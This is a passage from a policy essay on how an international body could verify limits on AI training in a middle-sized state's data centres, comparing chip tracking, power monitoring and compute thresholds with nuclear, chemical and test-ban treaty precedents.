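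This method is close to ready. Engineers have built a rough prototype for Nvidia's H100 chip, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* estimates that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing its own version, which would be optional for customers and relies on servers that Nvidia runs. The method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it cannot track chips in a warehouse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that the method's reliability depends on the chip's key staying secret.

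### Measuring electricity

A location check does not show what a chip is doing. Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which sensors outside the chips measure signals such as power use. The supervisor uses these signals to estimate how much computing the chips did, then subtracts the amount accounted for by the jobs the operator declared. A large remainder would call for an explanation. The supervisor would not need to see code or data, but it would need a good estimate of how much electricity each declared job should use, and researchers have not fully solved that problem.

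Newer work suggests that current alone can reveal more than a total. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A statistical model learned what the permitted work, answering queries and idling, looked like. It then flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had tried to disguise. In a test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds.

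The result is impressive for a single chip running a small model, but it does not show that the method would work in a national data centre. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each of 100,000 chips did the same, the supervisor would get more than 270,000 false alarms a day, although chips working on the same job could share one monitor. The method also needs a trustworthy recording of all permitted work, made on the state's own chips. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the alarm stayed on for almost all the time the chip was idle. A hospital that started using its chips in a new way might therefore set off alarms until someone updated the recording.

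The volume of data gives the state a practical argument for keeping the analysis at home. At the rate Kimpson sampled, 100,000 chips would produce about 3.5 million gigabytes of readings a day. A supervisor would have to analyse nearly all of this inside the building and could then send only the alarms abroad. The raw readings would be worth protecting because they would show when the army's chips were busy or idle.

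### Recording traffic and keeping logs

A supervisor would learn much more by recording the data that passes between machines. Baker and colleagues describe network taps that would copy a random sample of the traffic between servers or even individual chips. The supervisor could then check whether the traffic fits the declared job. The taps would hold parts of models and data, so the state would need assurance that this material could not leak. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine the design and that the state physically limit how much a tap can send. The strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the chips.

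*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes another design, in which a device at the point where data enters and leaves the building would compute a hash of each message. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if the message changes but cannot be turned back into the message. The state would keep the messages and send the supervisor only the hashes, which it could confirm with an optical splitter on the outgoing cable.

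The supervisor could later pick some hashes at random and require the state to produce the matching messages. A secure facility would check these messages without showing them to the supervisor. If the state had misreported one message in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it, however many messages there were in total. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have published only a design. The device would also miss computation whose results never left the building.

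The design reduces privacy at home. The state would have to store every message the agreement covers for as long as the supervisor might ask about it. The hospitals' queries contain patients' details, so keeping those details from foreign officials would require a large new archive of them inside the country.

Chips could also keep records. With a feature called secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which could sign a log of the code and data that went into each model. Developers have released a limited version of these signed logs. Confidential computing, a related feature, lets a program process one party's data without letting the other party read it. Some leading chips already have it, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot project to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, counting a chip's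 operations on the chip itself still needs research.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust these features. Harack and colleagues think confidential computing could allow a rapid start because it is already on the market. Baker and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, doubt that today's chips would withstand a determined state. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this security technology. If the agreement is between rivals, the doubters have the better case, because the likely attacker would be a well-funded intelligence service. Mistakes would also be expensive, because most flaws in finished hardware cannot be repaired. Replacing the national data centre's chips would cost $3 billion at the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues assume.

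### Re-running jobs and testing models

A log or a hash records what the operator claims to have run. To test the claim, the supervisor could rerun randomly chosen parts of the job and compare the results. That requires the real code, data and model, which the state will not want to hand to a foreign body. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. The state's data would be encrypted before it entered, the supervisor's tests would be kept secret, and only the result would leave the centre.

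Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the verifier would supply and guard the chips, while the state would control the outer doors and every cable. If the cluster stood abroad rather than in the supervised country, patients' records would cross the border, even though no foreign official could read them. Computing equipment that both sides trust is still a proposal, and Scher and Thiergart call it a "tall order". Repeating a job exactly is also difficult, because the same AI computation can give slightly different results each time.

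None of this shows whether a correctly declared model is dangerous. To find out, the verifier has to test the model itself, for example by checking whether it helps with weapons. In principle it could do so in the same neutral data centre. The verifier would want to hide its questions so that the developer could not prepare the model for them, but the state would worry that hidden questions were extracting its secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the output to very little information, such as a pass or a fail. Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of testing models is young, so a pass might not mean much even if the verification system worked perfectly.

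Under the MIRI draft, a state would have to report all the code and data for any training run in the draft's middle size range before the run began. The supervisor's staff could examine them under controls against copying, and the supervisor could also ask for copies of the model during training and at the end. Scher and colleagues do not want to rely on remote methods at first, because they think current chips have security holes. They would start with inspectors who have continuing access to the chips, and they cite an estimate that good on-chip methods need two to five years of development.

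### What a threshold means for one data centre

How closely a supervisor has to watch depends largely on the size of the training runs that an agreement limits. Suppose each of the 100,000 chips in the national data centre can perform about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and achieves 40% of that in practice. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold above which California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to a model, would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

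| Size of training run (operations) | All 100,000 chips | The 20,000 chips in the hospital's job | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 4 minutes | 21 minutes | 18 days |
| 10^23 | 42 minutes | 3.5 hours | 6 months |
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 35 hours | 5 years |
| 10^26 | 29 days | 5 months | 500 years |

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. It would require approval and monitoring for runs from 10^22 up to that limit, and would not restrict smaller runs. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues describe these numbers as guesses but give reasons for each.

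They chose 10^24 because it is slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for instance, took about 3 × 10^24. They want a margin because better methods will produce more capable models from the same amount of computing. They chose 10^22 because models of that size had so far seemed harmless and a hobbyist would not reach it by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, and reaching the banned level with only sixteen would take impractically long.

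The time needed depends on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 and two years to reach 10^24, compared with 18 days and five years in the table. They assume that the chips are busy 50% of the time and use less precise arithmetic that runs twice as fast. On their figures, the limit of 16 chips gives less protection than the table suggests, and they accept that the limit might have to fall to eight.

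These limits would be severe for the middle-sized state. Its national data centre could cross the banned level in seven hours, so monthly inspections would be of little use. The hospital's month-long job of adapting an existing model would take about 2 × 10^25 operations, 200 times the draft's separate limit of 10^23 for further training of existing models. The supervisor could make an exception for medical technology, but the hospital would need it before starting. Under a limit of 10^26, the hospital could do the job without asking the supervisor.

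The rule on 16 chips would also extend supervision beyond the national data centre. A university department with three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would have to declare them. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably spot only sites above about 10 MW, a tenth of the national data centre's power, so the state itself would have to search for smaller groups. Scher and colleagues expect national authorities to use sales records, interviews with technicians and, where they suspect concealment, the police, while the international body's inspectors oversee the process.

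A low limit also requires more precise instruments. If the supervisor's meters can account for 99% of the centre's computing, the missing 1% would come to about 1.3 × 10^25 operations over a year. That is more than twelve times the limit in the MIRI ban but only an eighth of a 10^26 limit. Electricity meters might therefore be enough to enforce a high limit, while a low one would need traffic records, logs and re-run jobs. A state that wants light monitoring has good reason to argue for a high limit, but that would also allow more dangerous models.

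### Who could stop the machines

A government can always switch off a data centre on its own territory by cutting the power. An outside body could order a shutdown without having any device in the building. Under the MIRI draft, the state would have to power chips down whenever the supervisor decided that it could not verify their use, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. A state could therefore have to power down its army's chips because a sensor was inadequate, even with no evidence that anyone had broken the rules.

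The same draft lists remote deactivation among its possible methods, which would let the council governing the treaty, at first the United States and China, disable chips directly. The version on the website If Anyone Builds It has the power-off rule but leaves out remote deactivation. This difference matters greatly to the supervised state. Its own officials would have to carry out a power-off order, so they could refuse and accept the consequences, but remote deactivation would take away that choice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classes off-switches and remote disablement as technologies that need research.

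A renewable licence would have much the same effect as an off-switch, but less visibly. The chip would need a signed permission from time to time and would slow down or stop without one. Unlike an off-switch, a licence would take effect if nobody acted, so a political quarrel, a lost key or an administrative failure at the licensing body could halt the hospitals' work. The state would have time to make other arrangements under a one-year licence, but almost none under a one-day licence.

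Baker and colleagues recommend requiring approval from several parties, which needs careful design when chips depend on licences. If three bodies all had to sign each renewal, any one of them could stop the chips by withholding its signature. If stopping the chips is to be a joint decision by all three, any one signature would have to be enough to renew the licence. The state could hold one of the three signing keys, but then nobody could stop its chips against its will.

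Baker and colleagues also describe a gentler version, in which the state's own machines issue the licences and the supervisor only sees that they have. The supervisor would learn which chips were running and could object, but could not veto the licences. A middle-sized state could accept this arrangement much more easily than an off-switch, because the state would still make every decision to stop a machine.

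Some limits work without any command from the supervisor. Training a large model across many chips requires them to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The national data centre would have about 780 such groups, which could run existing models for doctors and soldiers but could not efficiently train a large new one together. Very little information would have to leave the country, but the state would lose the ability to train large models even for purposes the treaty allowed.

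### The H20 complaint and the US Chip Security Act

States already suspect that foreign chips contain hidden controls. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to comply with American export limits. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain what the regulator called backdoor security risks in the chip. It cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and said American experts had described tracking and remote shut-off as mature technologies. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and a few days later its security chief argued that built-in kill switches would help hackers.

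The regulator published no technical evidence and may have had other motives, such as steering Chinese buyers towards domestic chips. But Nvidia could not prove its denial either. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, which is one reason they favour separate monitoring devices, which can be simple enough for both sides to examine. The dispute is a bad sign for any treaty that relied on features inside American chips, because China would have to trust the features it had complained about.

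The congressional proposal is now close to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Bill Huizenga's office. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman sponsoring the bill, has since said Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. In early December 2026 the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed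 a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not passed this one as of 5 December.

The committee's text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden destination. The mechanism need not be remote. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could choose any one of about four options, including periodic audits and location signals. The law would only require checks for diversion, not an off-switch.

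The requirement would apply to exports to allies as well as rivals. If the middle-sized state bought American chips for its data centre after the rule took effect, it would probably have to accept some form of location check as a condition of the sale. It would have no say over who held the results, and no treaty would limit what Washington could do with them.

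## What remote monitoring have states already accepted?

States have accepted remote monitoring of nuclear plants, nuclear explosions and missile forces, and they let foreign inspectors into chemical factories. Before agreeing, governments bargained over who could inspect, what the inspectors could see and who would receive the information. The terms they agreed on are the best evidence of what states might accept for AI infrastructure. The bargaining sometimes failed, as in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a year a ban on underground nuclear tests would need.

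### A nuclear power station under safeguards

Suppose the middle-sized state also has a nuclear power station. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use. The state and the agency sign an agreement based on the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement*, which sets out what each side may do.

IAEA monitoring starts from the state's own records of its nuclear fuel. The plant operator records the fuel that arrives, moves or leaves, and a national office reports the changes to the IAEA. After each stocktake the state has 30 days to send a full balance, and it must report a suspected loss within 72 hours, according to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016). The agency checks these records with its own measurements, but it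 may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If the state considers part of the plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors examine the design documents on the state's premises and leave them there.

The state can also refuse individual inspectors. The IAEA proposes each one by name and nationality, and the state has 30 days to respond. It can also object to someone later. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the agency's head can take the matter to its 35-member Board of Governors. Routine inspectors may go only to points in the plant that both sides have listed in advance, and state officials may escort them as long as this causes no delay. Inspectors may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff. The standard text caps routine inspection of a reactor at a sixth of a person-year annually, or 50 days' work for one inspector.

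Between visits, the IAEA monitors sites with seals and cameras. Inspectors attach seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras film places such as the ponds where used fuel cools. The agency may install equipment or attach seals only where the state has agreed to this in a detailed annex. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

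Many of these instruments, including cameras and radiation sensors, can now send their data to the agency's headquarters in Vienna or to its regional offices. This spares inspectors trips to collect recordings and lets staff notice early when a device is failing, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). In the year to June 2025 the agency approved routine remote transmission at reactors in the United Arab Emirates. In Ukraine, where inspectors could not always reach the plants, unattended instruments helped the agency keep track of nuclear material.

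The IAEA uses far less monitoring equipment than some AI proposals would need. It has fewer than 1,400 cameras across all the world's safeguarded plants, whereas putting a current probe on each chip in the national data centre would take 100,000 devices in one building. The IAEA can manage with few instruments because nuclear fuel is heavy, radioactive and mostly stationary, so a camera on a storage pond records almost everything that matters. A camera in a data centre would show whether the servers were still there, but not what they were computing.

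The agency then calculates how much material in each accounting zone it cannot account for, and reports the amount and its margin of error to the state. Each year it also draws a conclusion about the country as a whole. Elbalad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* (2026), citing the agency's annual statement, reports that for 2025 the agency reached conclusions for 179 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. For 75 states it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For another 63 with the same kinds of agreement, it concluded this only about the material they had declared, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material or activities.

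After more than half a century of inspections, the IAEA still finds it much easier to check a declared plant than to rule out a hidden one. An AI supervisor would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse, because chips leave nothing like the uranium traces that inspectors can find by wiping surfaces near a suspected site.

### Limits on the IAEA's own powers

The safeguards agreement gives some protection against the gradual loss of sovereignty that the Danube commission illustrated. Any amendment needs the state's consent, so when the agency sought wider powers after missing Iraq's secret weapons programme, it had to offer states a separate agreement. This was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places at short notice. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had brought a protocol into force. In the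 other 47, the agency still had no lasting right to the wider powers. Governments could therefore accept the original safeguards without committing themselves to whatever the agency later thought necessary.

The agreement also bars the IAEA from publishing what it learns or passing it to any other state, organisation or person. But the agency may give specific information to its Board of Governors, which is made up of governments, where its work requires it. A middle-sized state that agreed to a similar clause for its data centre would need to ask which governments sat on the board and how much detail they could request.

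Disputes usually go to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both sides. The state picks one, the agency picks another, and those two choose a chair. But arbitrators cannot review the board's finding on the most serious question, which is whether the agency can verify that a state has not diverted material to weapons. The board makes that finding after giving the state a chance to offer reassurance. If an AI treaty copied this arrangement, arbitrators could settle an argument about where to place a sensor, but a board of other governments would decide whether the hospital's month-long job was forbidden training.

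These protections do not make the system equal. The treaty does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises to accept safeguards, though they have volunteered some facilities for IAEA inspection. The United States also signed an Additional Protocol but kept a "National Security Exclusion" that lets federal agencies withhold access and information, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a government analysis of the protocol. An AI regime that exempted the two countries with most of the world's AI compute would repeat this division, and other states would have good reason to refuse it.

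### Chemical plants and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens parts of the civilian chemical industry to inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague runs it and relies mainly on visits. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts the number of OPCW inspectors at about 100. The convention matters for AI because its drafters had to let outsiders into buildings that hold many secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

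Their solution was managed access. When a member demands a surprise inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays. It may limit sample analysis to checking for particular banned or controlled chemicals, so the inspectors do not learn the rest of a company's recipe. It may also ask the inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering them all. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

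Much of this would work in a data centre. Staff could switch off screens before an inspector entered the server halls to count chips. The limit on chemical samples also resembles the proposal by Baker and colleagues to let a test of an AI model produce only a pass or a fail. The main difficulty is that the evidence of forbidden training is in the same computers that the host would want to log off, whereas a chemical plant can log off its computers and still let inspectors sample the tank.

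The convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the suspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 states can stop the inspection only if three-quarters vote against it within 12 hours. Yet no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A government that did so would have to reveal some of its intelligence and risk a retaliatory request, and if the inspectors found nothing, the suspect would look innocent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states hold back when a great power backs the suspected violator.

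They therefore propose that in an AI treaty unusual readings from monitoring equipment should trigger inspections automatically, without any state having to make an accusation. This would solve the problem of states being reluctant to accuse each other, but it would also remove a filter that now protects them from needless inspections. Automatic inspections would need instruments with far fewer false alarms than Kimpson's current monitor, or a panel that reviewed each alarm before inspectors travelled. The panel's members would again have to decide whom to suspect.

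### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. A factory at Votkinsk in Russia assembled a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, but one of that missile's stages closely resembled a stage of the SS-20. To make sure no SS-20s left the factory among the permitted missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside the plant for thirteen years and checked the trucks that came out. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah.

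The inspectors watched the exits and had no general right to enter the production halls, so each side could keep its methods secret. Cankaya and colleagues' proposed device would similarly record messages where data enters and leaves a building. Watching the exits worked well at Votkinsk because a missile stage is too large to leave by any other route. Someone could carry an AI model out of a data centre on a pocket-sized drive, so monitoring would have to cover the doors as well as every cable.

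Both governments also accepted surveillance they could not easily prevent. From 1972, in the first agreements limiting strategic arms, each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of verification, chiefly spy satellites, and not to use deliberate concealment to obstruct them. Each side had already photographed the other from space, and the promises made this surveillance legitimate between them. Later treaties repeated the promises, including New START, which ended in 2026.

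A similar clause would suit data centres. If states promised not to hide cooling equipment, which helps analysts estimate a site's power, they would give other states useful information with little burden on themselves. A middle-sized state without its own satellites could buy images or rely on an international body to buy them. The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua.

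### The 1963 dispute and the test-ban network

By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Each could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three on-site inspections a year and was willing to allow a few automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil. The United States asked for seven inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that the negotiators also disagreed about procedures and treaty wording, but the gap between three and seven came to symbolize the whole dispute.

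Both numbers were political judgments, not seismologists' calculations. Each government weighed how much doubt it could live with against how much spying the inspections might permit. The negotiators failed to agree on a number, and the treaty signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the two countries could monitor from outside. It left out underground tests because monitoring them would have required letting inspectors in. The two countries went on to explode more than a thousand nuclear devices underground.

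An AI agreement could fail in the same way. States might limit only the training runs that satellites and electricity meters can reveal, and leave smaller or better hidden ones unrestricted. Daley expects arguments about how large an undeclared run monitors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. He takes a precedent from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Setting off an explosion in a large enough underground cavity weakens its seismic signal, and opponents of a test ban used the most generous assumptions about this method to argue that no ban was verifiable. The method can work, but they gave less attention to how difficult it was and how likely a state was to be caught.

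An international group of scientific experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas for a monitoring system before governments agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The resulting network has 337 planned facilities, including seismic stations, underwater microphones, detectors of very low-frequency sound and laboratories that look for radioactive particles. The host countries own and operate the stations and send the data to a centre in Vienna, which shares the data and its analyses with all members, so no single government controls the evidence.

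Seismic stations intrude very little, because they record vibrations from distant explosions and gather little about their host country. Nobody has found a signal from AI training that instruments in another country can detect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest a global network that would instead collect electricity-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and measurements that operators volunteer. These sources could show that a country had far more computing capacity than it had declared, but they would reveal little about the jobs running on it. Cloud records would also be far more intrusive than seismic data, because they would contain information about private customers.

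An inspection of a suspicious site under the test-ban treaty needs 30 of the 51 votes on the Executive Council, so 22 members can block it by voting no or abstaining. Under the chemical convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members vote against it. The test-ban rule is much safer for a government worried about harassment, but a powerful state with many allies could also exploit it more easily to avoid inspection. Both treaties let the inspected state protect secrets unrelated to the suspicion.

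Nobody has yet used the on-site inspection procedure in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway and detected all of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. Governments have thus been more willing to share data from fixed instruments than to commit to inspections.

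### Who inspects whom

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for wider patterns in a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They sorted inspectors into those one party sends to another, those who work for a body the treaty creates, and those borrowed from an existing organisation. They treated the last two groups as institutional inspectors.

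Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors in 47.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% for bilateral treaties. Two states can inspect each other, but a hundred states doing so in pairs would have 4,950 relationships to manage. A neutral secretariat can also produce findings that are harder to dismiss as political. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by a treaty partner. The IAEA's cameras and the test-ban stations are leading examples. All ten clauses that protect satellites and similar national means of verification, and all seven bans on concealment, came from bilateral treaties.

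The paper finds strong precedent here for an international AI inspectorate. The evidence is suggestive, but a share of 47.4% means that multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors slightly less often than others. The sample is small, and mechanisms from the same treaty are not independent. The figures also cannot show that an international body makes states more willing to accept remote monitoring, because such bodies tend to oversee many civilian sites over many years, and that work would favour cameras and sensors whoever did it.

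In these treaties, states more often accepted continuous monitoring instruments from an organisation they belonged to than from a rival, and this is the finding that matters most for a middle-sized state. The two superpowers did accept close monitoring by each other, but each had the same rights in return. A middle-sized state dealing with one large power alone would probably have neither membership nor reciprocal rights, and the location checks proposed in the US Chip Security Act would give it neither.

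### Dual use

The weapons regimes are an imperfect guide because AI chips have so many uses. Weapons inspectors have long dealt with mixed uses too, so the contrast Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw between AI chips and sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, is a little too sharp. Factories use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, but it is also an ingredient for mustard gas, so the Chemical Weapons Convention controls it. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. In these cases inspectors can measure something physical that separates permitted from suspicious activity, such as the proportion of fissile uranium in a sample.

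AI has no equally reliable measure, since the number of operations in a training run only roughly indicates what the model can do. Daley adds that some recent models gain abilities by doing more computation while they answer, so a developer may not need a new training run. He thinks a limit on training compute gives useful warning but does not control capability.

Some dual-use technology has proved too difficult for states to monitor. Daley cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from above, while a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may hold valuable trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international inspection system, partly for this reason and partly because governments disagreed about commercial confidentiality, defence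 research and export controls. Like silos, data centres are large, fixed and easy to recognise from above, but like fermenters, they have many possible uses and may hold trade secrets. States may therefore agree to count and locate data centres well before they agree to let anyone examine the computing jobs they run.

### Speed of change

For decades, the IAEA has used 8 kilograms as the approximate amount of plutonium a country needs for a first bomb. The Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 procedures remain largely adequate because the weapons have not changed much. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities are superseded every six to 24 months, so inspectors would have to revise their methods continually.

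Even the quicker procedures in existing treaties would have trouble keeping up with AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members update its lists of controlled chemicals without a full treaty amendment. After a Novichok nerve agent was used in an attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to the lists. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack, which is longer than the slowest AI cycle in that estimate.

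A faster regime would have to let a technical body change thresholds on its own authority, which would weaken the protection that the IAEA's amendment rule gives. A state that had accepted a limit of 10^26 operations might face a limit of 10^25 a year later. At the speed assumed earlier, the national data centre would reach the lower limit in about three days instead of 29. As a compromise, members could let the body move the threshold within a range they had agreed in advance, and require their approval for any change beyond it.

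### Inspectors' pay

IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The expense is manageable, because a hundred inspectors at the engineers' salaries would cost $50 million to $300 million a year, at most a tenth of the $3 billion cost of the chips in one national data centre. Many tasks, such as counting chips and checking seals, do not require a leading engineer.

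Divided loyalties are a more serious concern. AI companies would want to hire people who had spent years inside their competitors' data centres, and an inspector hoping for such a job might be lenient or memorise confidential information. The OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years and already loses experienced staff as a result. An AI body with the same rule would regularly send well-informed people back to industry. The host's right to reject an inspector would help less than it does in nuclear safeguards, because the state would have to guess where each person would work next. A ban on joining AI companies for some years after leaving would offer more protection, though it would make recruitment harder.

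### Military work in the same building

A state may withdraw nuclear material from IAEA safeguards for a military use that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid, such as submarine fuel. It must tell the agency, promise not to make explosives with the material and report the total quantity outside safeguards. The state needs the agency's agreement only on matters such as timing and reporting. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or to learn classified details about it. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

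A similar exemption would be much more dangerous in an AI treaty. If the army withdrew 20,000 of the national data centre's 100,000 chips from monitoring, those chips could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about 35 hours. Inspectors can weigh and test submarine fuel when it is returned, but returned chips would look the same whatever the army had run on them.

Without an exemption, the supervisor would watch military work. Daley warns that records of chip use could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support its armed forces. Better analysis makes the problem worse, because a rival can learn more from the same records and may keep them until more capable AI can interpret them. States would then share less data, and monitors would become less certain and ask for more access, which would increase the fear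 of spying. Daley concludes that better monitoring can make agreement harder to reach.

This is a real risk, but its seriousness depends on the kind of data. Seismology also improved after 1963, which helped governments reach the 1996 treaty because seismic readings reveal little besides earthquakes and explosions. Records of chip use reveal much more. Daley's main remedy is to design each channel so that information about compliance can be separated from other information, and to let the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He accepts that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile government for large AI systems.

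The state could avoid part of the problem by moving the army's 20,000 chips into their own hall and connecting them only in groups of 128, with slow links between groups, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. Inspectors could check the wiring with the screens off and the equipment covered, much as chemical inspectors do, and learn nothing about the army's jobs. One group working alone would need about seven and a half months to reach 10^24 operations. The army could keep its planning and intelligence work secret, but it would have to give up training large models there.

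## What happens when a state stops cooperating?

A state that wants to escape supervision can leave the treaty, or it can remain a member and stop complying. A right to leave helps keep a state independent, as the Permanent Court reasoned about Austria, but it also worries the other members, who accepted limits because they expected everyone to keep them. Governments have often stopped cooperating without leaving, and their supervisors have sometimes lost knowledge they could never recover.

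### The law of leaving

Article X of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is a typical exit clause for an arms treaty. A member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events, but it judges for itself whether the events are serious enough. An ordinary safeguards agreement lasts only as long as membership, so the IAEA loses its right under that agreement to inspect a state that withdraws. The state remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member, as the Security Council affirmed in Resolution 1887 (2009).

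Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members of a treaty without an exit clause cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that they can. Even then, they must give twelve months' notice. An AI treaty without an exit clause might therefore bind its members more tightly than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does.

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one side of a two-party treaty violates an essential provision, the other may suspend or end the treaty. In a treaty with many members, the others must agree unanimously to end it. But a single member may suspend its own duties if one state's breach radically changes the position of all the others. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, and a limit on large training runs would probably qualify too. If a great power broke the limit, a middle-sized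 state with a national data centre could then lawfully stop observing it.

A state can also try to leave a treaty by arguing that circumstances have changed fundamentally. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets strict conditions for this, and the International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1973 and again in 1997. Article 73 leaves open how war affects a treaty.

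### North Korea's one-day notice

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but admitted inspectors only in 1992. Their samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites, North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would withdraw from the treaty. It suspended the notice on 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In the spring of 1994, while inspectors were at Yongbyon, it unloaded the fuel from its reactor there in a way that prevented them from working out how much plutonium the reactor had produced in earlier years.

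In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze the Yongbyon plants in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. For eight years, IAEA seals, cameras and resident inspectors covered the reactor, the reprocessing plant and about 8,000 used fuel rods. The agency knew the frozen plants well but had little insight into the rest of the country. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium elsewhere in the country.

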